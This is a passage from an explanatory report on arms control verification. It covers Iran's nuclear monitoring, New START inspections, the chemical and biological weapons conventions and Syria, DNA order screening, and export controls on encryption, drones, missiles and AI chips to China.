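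Commercial satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA could see damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and regular vehicle traffic at the mouth of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium, but it could not see what the vehicles carried. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

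Iran justified its refusal by telling the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who located the uranium would also be locating a target. But a government that wanted to keep the uranium for a bomb could give the same reason, so outsiders can't tell Iran's motive from the refusal.

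On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The council had imposed sanctions after a similar report in 2006, but Russia and China voted against this one and can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Diplomacy also stalled. President Trump announced on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, Davenport and Rostampour report in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

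The strikes were denial by force, and they set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They also caused inspectors to lose track of uranium that needs little further enrichment for use in weapons and that a few lorries could move. Whether the strikes made the world safer depends on where that uranium is.

A dispute over Iran also divided the NPT's review conference in May 2026. The final draft contained a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue also deadlocked each of the 2015 and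 2022 conferences, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Viet mentioned difficulties with other sections too, so dropping the sentence on Iran might not have produced consensus. The treaty's obligations do not depend on the conferences' final documents, but three failures in a row make it harder to agree on anything new.

### How the United States and Russia counted missiles

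The INF Treaty set a limit of zero, which made compliance easy to check. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and any banned missile found after that would have been a violation. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and later displayed the missile's container and launcher, but the display could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

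New START, in force from 2011, was harder to verify because both sides could keep weapons, which then had to be counted. The treaty capped warheads and limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each missile had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved one between bases or took it out of service. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host's crew opened the missile's nose and covered the warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

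Random selection made even a small number of visits effective. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, ten random checks, about a year's worth, would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. After two years the chance would be 88 per cent.

By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty. The treaty's warhead count had gaps, since each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and warheads in storage did not count at all. The inspections ended for reasons unrelated to the verification method. The two sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia blocked their return in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine.

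New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated a successor, but Donald Trump rejected the offer. Daryl Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), treats this as a wasted opportunity. The United States argued that a new agreement should include China, which is expanding its arsenal and which New START did not limit. Six months later there were no talks, and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

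Accepting the offer would have committed the United States to little, since it was a political promise that either side could drop. The promise would also have been worth less than the treaty because, without inspectors, neither side can check how many warheads are on each missile, and both have spare warheads to add.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them. They also repeated the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Kimball calls this useful but far from sufficient, and notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

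China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left that condition out. The omission hints at movement but does not establish a change of policy, and the dialogue would be an easy way to find out whether it was deliberate.

### Whether deterrence kept the peace

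Some strategists think treaties made little difference. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war, whether or not arms limits were in force, and fear of retaliation seems a more likely reason than a ceiling on launchers. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in 1981 that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make more countries cautious, which means the NPT might even make some wars more likely.

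The main counterargument is the record of near-accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence before a single switch stopped it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

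Believers in deterrence can answer that all of these incidents ended well and that fear of nuclear war made people like Petrov careful, but fear of a surprise attack also gave Petrov only minutes to decide.

The world has gone 80 years without a nuclear war, which could mean that the system works or that it has been moderately lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been less than 2 per cent, so the annual risk was probably below 5 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 45 per cent.

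Treaties cannot be credited with the peace either. They helped cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. That leaves fewer to drop by mistake, but a false alarm is just as dangerous with 12,000. The case for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is stronger, and someone who trusts deterrence can accept it. Each new nuclear state has to build its own warning systems and train its own crews, and it may have hostile neighbours whose missiles would arrive in less time than Petrov had.

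## Chemical and biological weapons compared

Nuclear inspectors can count a rare material. Inspectors of chemical and biological weapons would have no equivalent, because these weapons come from the same industries as plastics, pesticides, vaccines and beer. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both use purpose to decide what is banned, and they have nearly the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Comparing the two gives some idea of what inspectors contribute and why some technologies are so hard to inspect.

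Diplomats first dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but let states make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, since armies relied on them less, and President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme the following year. Governments signed the biological convention in 1972 but did not sign the chemical one until 1993.

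### Lists, declarations and inspections

Lawyers call the chemical convention's test of purpose the general purpose criterion. It covers even chemicals not yet invented, but inspectors can't use it to decide where to look, because so many factories handle poisonous chemicals. The convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

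| Category | Example | Civilian use | What governments declare | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Nearly everything; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in all, for research, medicine and protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Plants above a yearly threshold of 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
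| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | Solvents, pesticides, medicines | Plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | 130 |

These 200 inspections took place in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A team compares a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The host gets two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 or unlisted plant. Inspectors planned to take and analyse samples on only six missions in 2025. There are several thousand unlisted plants, so a typical one is likely to be inspected less than once a decade.

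Challenge inspections, which parties can demand of each other at short notice, are meant to fill the gaps. They can take place anywhere on the accused state's territory, and the state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit the team to randomly chosen rooms. These rules, known as managed access, are meant to balance transparency against security.

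No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the inspectors cannot start one themselves. States hold back partly because a search that found nothing would help a guilty state and embarrass the accuser, which might then face a demand for an inspection in return. When Sudan faced accusations of chemical attacks in its civil war, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked it for explanations through the Executive Council in 2025, but no state asked for inspectors.

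The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest success is the destruction of old arsenals. In July 2023 American workers destroyed the last declared munition, a sarin rocket in Kentucky, completing the destruction of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that eight countries had declared. Japan is still recovering chemical shells that its army abandoned in China. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

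These figures cover only the stockpiles that governments declared. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Novichoks were not on the schedules until members added them in 2019.

A more recent poisoning falls under both treaties. In February 2026 five European governments announced that epibatidine had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies poisoning him. Epibatidine is a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise, and it is not on the chemical convention's schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The biological convention also bans toxins, so a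 government could complain under either treaty, but only the chemical convention has laboratories to test the samples.

### Syria hid weapons from its inspectors

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September. Foreign ships took away about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But in 2014 government helicopters began dropping cylinders of chlorine, and in 2017 the air force used sarin again.

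Inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong, and they listed 26 issues that Syria had failed to explain, some involving large quantities of chemical agents. But they could not tell from the gaps where the weapons were, and by early 2026 they had settled only seven of the issues.

After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government wanted the inspectors' help. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) estimates that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). That August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria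 since 2014, according to the UN account in The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, chemists from the old programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors waited until they could travel safely and arrived in January 2026, a month after the cylinders had been removed, reportedly to a scrapyard.

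The penalties for Syria were mild, and identifying the attackers took years. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's vote, the first time they had done this to any member, and in July 2026 the Executive Council restored it, according to Newsday. In January 2026 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. A state has little to fear from the OPCW if it expects a finding to take nine years and the penalty to be a suspended vote. The findings may still matter in court, because the OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that helps prosecutors.

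The convention has a different weakness when it comes to tear gas. It lets police use the gas but bans it in war, because soldiers may mistake it for a lethal chemical and retaliate with something deadlier. States must declare their tear gas but need not let anyone inspect it. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the organisation three times sent Ukrainian samples from the front line to two laboratories, which separately identified CS, a common tear gas. The tests did not show who had used it, and the OPCW has a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria.

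Ukraine investigated one 2024 attack itself, with OPCW help, and blamed Russian troops. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy responded that Ukraine's report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. A report by one side in a war will persuade fewer people than an independent one, even if its investigators handled the samples carefully.

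### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

A chemical arsenal big enough for a war weighs thousands of tonnes, and a state has to store it. A biological arsenal can be far smaller, and a state need not keep one at all if it can grow a new stock when needed. Bacteria that divide every half-hour multiply about a million-fold in ten hours, as long as food and space last. The material accounting used for uranium does not work for organisms that reproduce, because a laboratory could supply a weapons programme and still have every vial on its inventory in place.

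Equipment does not reliably reveal a biological weapons programme either. Vaccine makers use fermenters and freeze-dryers, and some have to grow the germ their vaccine protects against. Researchers developing defences also need dangerous strains. Samples can mislead too. Anthrax lives in the soil of many countries, so a positive swab may have a natural explanation, and a clean tank proves little because factories sterilise tanks between batches.

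Companies have their own reason to keep inspectors out. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal what the plant makes, but a sample from a biotechnology plant may contain the cells that make the product, and a rival could grow them. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for military secrets therefore also applies to commercial ones. Inspectors could test samples on site and leave them there, but the company would have to trust that nothing left the building.

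### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it began violating the treaty almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that made medicines and vaccines and also developed weapons. Biopreparat and its military counterparts eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

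In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious, but the Biological Weapons Convention's only formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, and from President Boris Yeltsin, who admitted the programme's existence in 1992. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

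Inspectors might not have done better. American and British experts toured Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 with Pasechnik's account to guide them. They saw much that looked like weapons work, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for each item. Visits under a later agreement ended in the mid-1990s without reaching Russia's military laboratories.

The scandal persuaded governments to try to add inspections to the convention. Talks on a protocol opened in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and submit to investigations if another party suspected a violation.

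On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, objecting that it would not detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Both objections can hold at once, as Coe and Vaynman show with a model, although critics found it odd to call the same inspections too weak and too intrusive.

Politics also helped end the talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The new Bush administration disliked several treaties and soon left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Other governments had already weakened the draft protocol, and some wanted it to loosen export controls. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

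Without inspectors, nobody can settle a false accusation either. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were making biological weapons, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained, so no investigation took place.

### The talks of 2026

The convention's members have a working group on strengthening it, which must report to a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, delegates moved into small groups and made progress on creating a body to advise them on new science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained divided over trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes, and others want to keep their right to refuse risky transfers. Five days of negotiation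 remained after the session for a report covering seven subjects, including verification.

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he complained that the convention still has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. The members have discussed both for decades.

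In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data it would use. Software could probably compare trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and members' yearly data returns much faster than the convention's four staff can. But it would not give inspectors access to closed laboratories, where the evidence of the Soviet weapons program was, and governments would still have to trust whoever built it.

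James Lewis (2026), a technology specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, doubts that governments can agree on AI and biological weapons at all. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, he argues that the nuclear agreements grew out of a fear that Soviet and American leaders shared after the Cuban missile crisis, and that Washington, Beijing and Moscow share no such fear of AI. He says that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to start because each extra participant makes agreement harder. He also sees dual use as an obstacle. Officials once considered restricting breweries because their equipment can also grow germs.

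Lewis also thinks the danger is smaller than people fear, because biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and AI affects only how they are made. The experience of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports this view. Despite having money and trained scientists, it failed in its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and turned to sarin. But Lewis overstates the case in writing that biological weapons have been used only in two small incidents. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The risk of infecting oneself also deters governments more than it deters a cult that expects the world to end.

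NTI is more hopeful than Lewis about the existing convention. It cites the August compromises as evidence that 189 parties can make progress, and argues that decisions in the coming months will determine whether the convention can adapt to new technology. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) takes a similar view. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures should cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as those that AI makes possible. UNIDIR has also brought diplomats and scientists together to discuss what science could offer, from expert advice to practical tools (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*).

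The two sides agree more than they appear to, since Lewis would also start from what existing agreements lack. Lewis is probably right that a new treaty on AI and biology is out of reach for now. An advisory body would require much less of governments, and it could warn them about a new danger even if they never let in inspectors. Neither a treaty nor an advisory body would do much about a small group working in secret, because such a group is not a party to any agreement.

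### Screening DNA orders

A small group trying to make a biological weapon may still need to buy supplies. Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. Those companies can check who is ordering and which sequence they want, so control has partly moved to them.

Screening software first compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks whether the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason for the order. This second step matters because malicious orders are so rare that most flagged orders will be harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in a million is malicious, and the software flags it along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag about 10,000, and all but one would be harmless. The company then has to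 judge what the customer intends to do with the sequence, just as a chemical inspector has to judge what somebody intends to do with a drum of chlorine.

Most gene synthesis screening is voluntary. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common rules, but companies outside it can sell without screening, and those that screen pay for checks that their competitors avoid. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union, for orders from private buyers as well as publicly funded ones.

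Researchers testing tools that screen DNA orders have found that some dangerous orders get through, and developers have since improved the tools. Screening also works only while laboratories buy their DNA from a limited number of sellers. Benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken this control unless their manufacturers build in the same checks.

### What the comparison isolates

The two treaties differ in more than the technology they cover, which makes it hard to isolate the technology's effect. One other difference is when they were negotiated. When the biological convention was signed in 1972, the Soviet Union had never accepted foreign inspectors at its military sites. By the time the chemical convention was signed in 1993, the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors under the INF Treaty and then dissolved, so the negotiators could ask for much more verification.

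Timing cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the biological protocol failed in 2001, only eight years after governments signed the chemical convention. Many of the same diplomats took part, and they had a working inspectorate to copy.

Industry may explain part of the difference. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and hosted trial visits. They also lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, because its limits on trade with non-members would have cost them export sales if the United States had stayed out. Drug companies had no such incentive and resisted routine visits to their plants. They resisted partly because the technology gave them more to lose from a stolen sample, so the influence of industry is hard to separate from the influence of biology.

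The chemical inspectors also spent their first 26 years watching states destroy declared weapons, which gave them experience and visible results. Biological inspectors would not have had this work, because no party declared a biological stockpile.

Dual use alone cannot explain the difference in inspection, because both treaties define a weapon by its purpose and both industries are enormous. Vaynman and Volpe gave the two technologies identical scores for distinguishability and integration, so those measures do not explain it either. More likely causes, which they did not score, are how little material a weapon needs, whether that material can reproduce, and how much a single sample reveals.

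Inspectors helped detect cheating, but only to a limited extent. The OPCW was reporting gaps in Syria's declaration within about a year of Syria joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the Soviet Union's Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. This difference is partly due to the countries themselves, since Syria was weak, at war and closely watched, while the Soviet Union was a closed superpower. Outsiders did not gain access to secret sites in either country by raising doubts. Syria's sites became accessible after Assad fell, and Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories.

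## The record of export controls, from Cold War lists to AI chips

Export controls let a government restrict what its own companies sell to a rival, even when it cannot get inspectors into the rival's laboratories. The controls start with a list that defines goods by technical details, such as a machine tool's precision or a chip's speed. A company needs a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination. Officials ask who the buyer is and what it will do with the item, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They may later visit the buyer to check that the item is still there. Re-export rules require the buyer to get permission before reselling the item, and American rules also cover some goods made entirely abroad if the factory used American technology. Penalties in the United States include fines, up to 20 years in prison and a ban on buying from American suppliers.

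Export controls work best when few companies make the item, the buyer would need years to replace it, officials can trace it after it leaves the factory, and all the main exporting governments refuse the same customers. The first case in the table met these conditions least well.

| Case | Few suppliers | Slow to replace | Easy to trace | Exporters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software in the 1990s | No | No | No, since copying is free | In part |
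| Parts in Russian and Iranian drones | No, for most parts | Seldom | No | Western governments do, China does not |
| Missiles and large drones | For missiles more than drones | Years for missiles | Whole missiles, but not small parts | Members do, North Korea and China are outside |
| Cold War technology | Mostly | Years for the best computers and machine tools | In part | Yes, with many disputes |
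| AI chips | Yes | Years | Poorly | Largely on chipmaking tools, less on resale |

### Encryption software and drone parts

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export only weakened versions with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break one of these keys in eight days. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States have 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

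Foreigners got strong encryption despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters published PGP's code as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

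The electronic parts in drones are physical goods, but they are small, cheap and widely sold. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, took apart four Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. It found more than 500 components from over 70 manufacturers, and 82 per cent came from US-based companies. The same year the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, counted at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons systems. Only about 80 of those kinds were subject to American export controls. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had fired in one night contained more than 100,000 foreign parts.

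A maker's name on a chip does not show that the maker sold it to Russia or Iran, because distributors resell parts many times. The counts show that Russia can still get parts in large numbers, often through traders in China and Hong Kong, but not how many weapons it would have built without controls. Controls on such parts probably do more to raise the price and delay delivery than to stop Russia from getting them.

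### Missiles and CoCom

Long-range missiles are much harder than drones to assemble from shop-bought parts. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies the same threshold to both, a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range, and its members normally refuse to export complete missiles above it or major parts such as rocket stages. The regime and American pressure helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing in the 1980s with European suppliers. But North Korea, which is not a member, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan, and Iran learned to make its own.

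The Missile Technology Control Regime's 500-kilogram payload threshold works poorly for drones, which can be deadly with a much smaller payload. Turkey, a member, could freely offer its Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms. China, which is not a member, sold larger armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates when the United States would not. In 2020 the United States loosened its own rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which includes most armed drones.

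The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) came closer to meeting all four conditions. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, but any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Its members made most of the world's best computers and machine tools, which the Soviet Union could not quickly copy.

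Enforcement still depended on each member's customs officers. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false papers to sell milling machines and controllers to the Soviet Union for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though some had become quieter before the machines arrived.

Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, as CoCom's supporters wanted, but central planning would have held them back too, so the controls cannot explain the whole lag. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that American controls cost the country $9.3 billion and led to the loss of 188,000 jobs in 1985. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not let members veto one another's exports.

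### Chokepoints and rules for AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies and an American one supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But AI chips are harder to trace than those items, because ordinary businesses buy millions of them.

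The United States began controlling exports of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. The controls restrict China's access to the chips and the tools for making them. Officials chose to restrict hardware because larger training runs had been producing more capable AI, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of advanced chipmaking tools, soon imposed similar controls.

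Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before the United States required licences for it in April 2025. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began reviewing certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

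The rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a datacentre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A datacentre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already serves them has 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes for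 smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading company uses to train a model. Chinese companies can still legally build datacentres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

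### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI blended two estimates. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of chips equal to about 282,000 H100s. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells.

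The first method's estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators detect. If half of the 282,000 reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 560,000. With a detection rate of 10 per cent it is 1.4 million, and with 80 per cent it is about 180,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates across this range plausible.

Individual cases are also uncertain. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but courts have yet to test many such allegations. Nvidia's auditors could not at first find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

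Trade records provide separate evidence that AI chips may be reaching China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues explain that such gaps can have innocent explanations, since China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan, for example, records where it ships them. But they think many of the servers contain AI chips because the average price was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records and found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases as well as through Southeast Asia.

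Nvidia had called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has developed software to track its chips, and some researchers want chips that report their own use.

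Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing power. That is a serious leak, but the controls may still have kept out many more chips than they let through.

### The effect on hardware and the effect on capability

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity rented abroad, compared with a world total of about 20 million.

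Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill the gap left by export controls. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls also cover this memory and the tools for making it, so they probably account for much of the shortage.

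The gap between the best models is much smaller. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best proprietary models first reached the same score as an open-weight model. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

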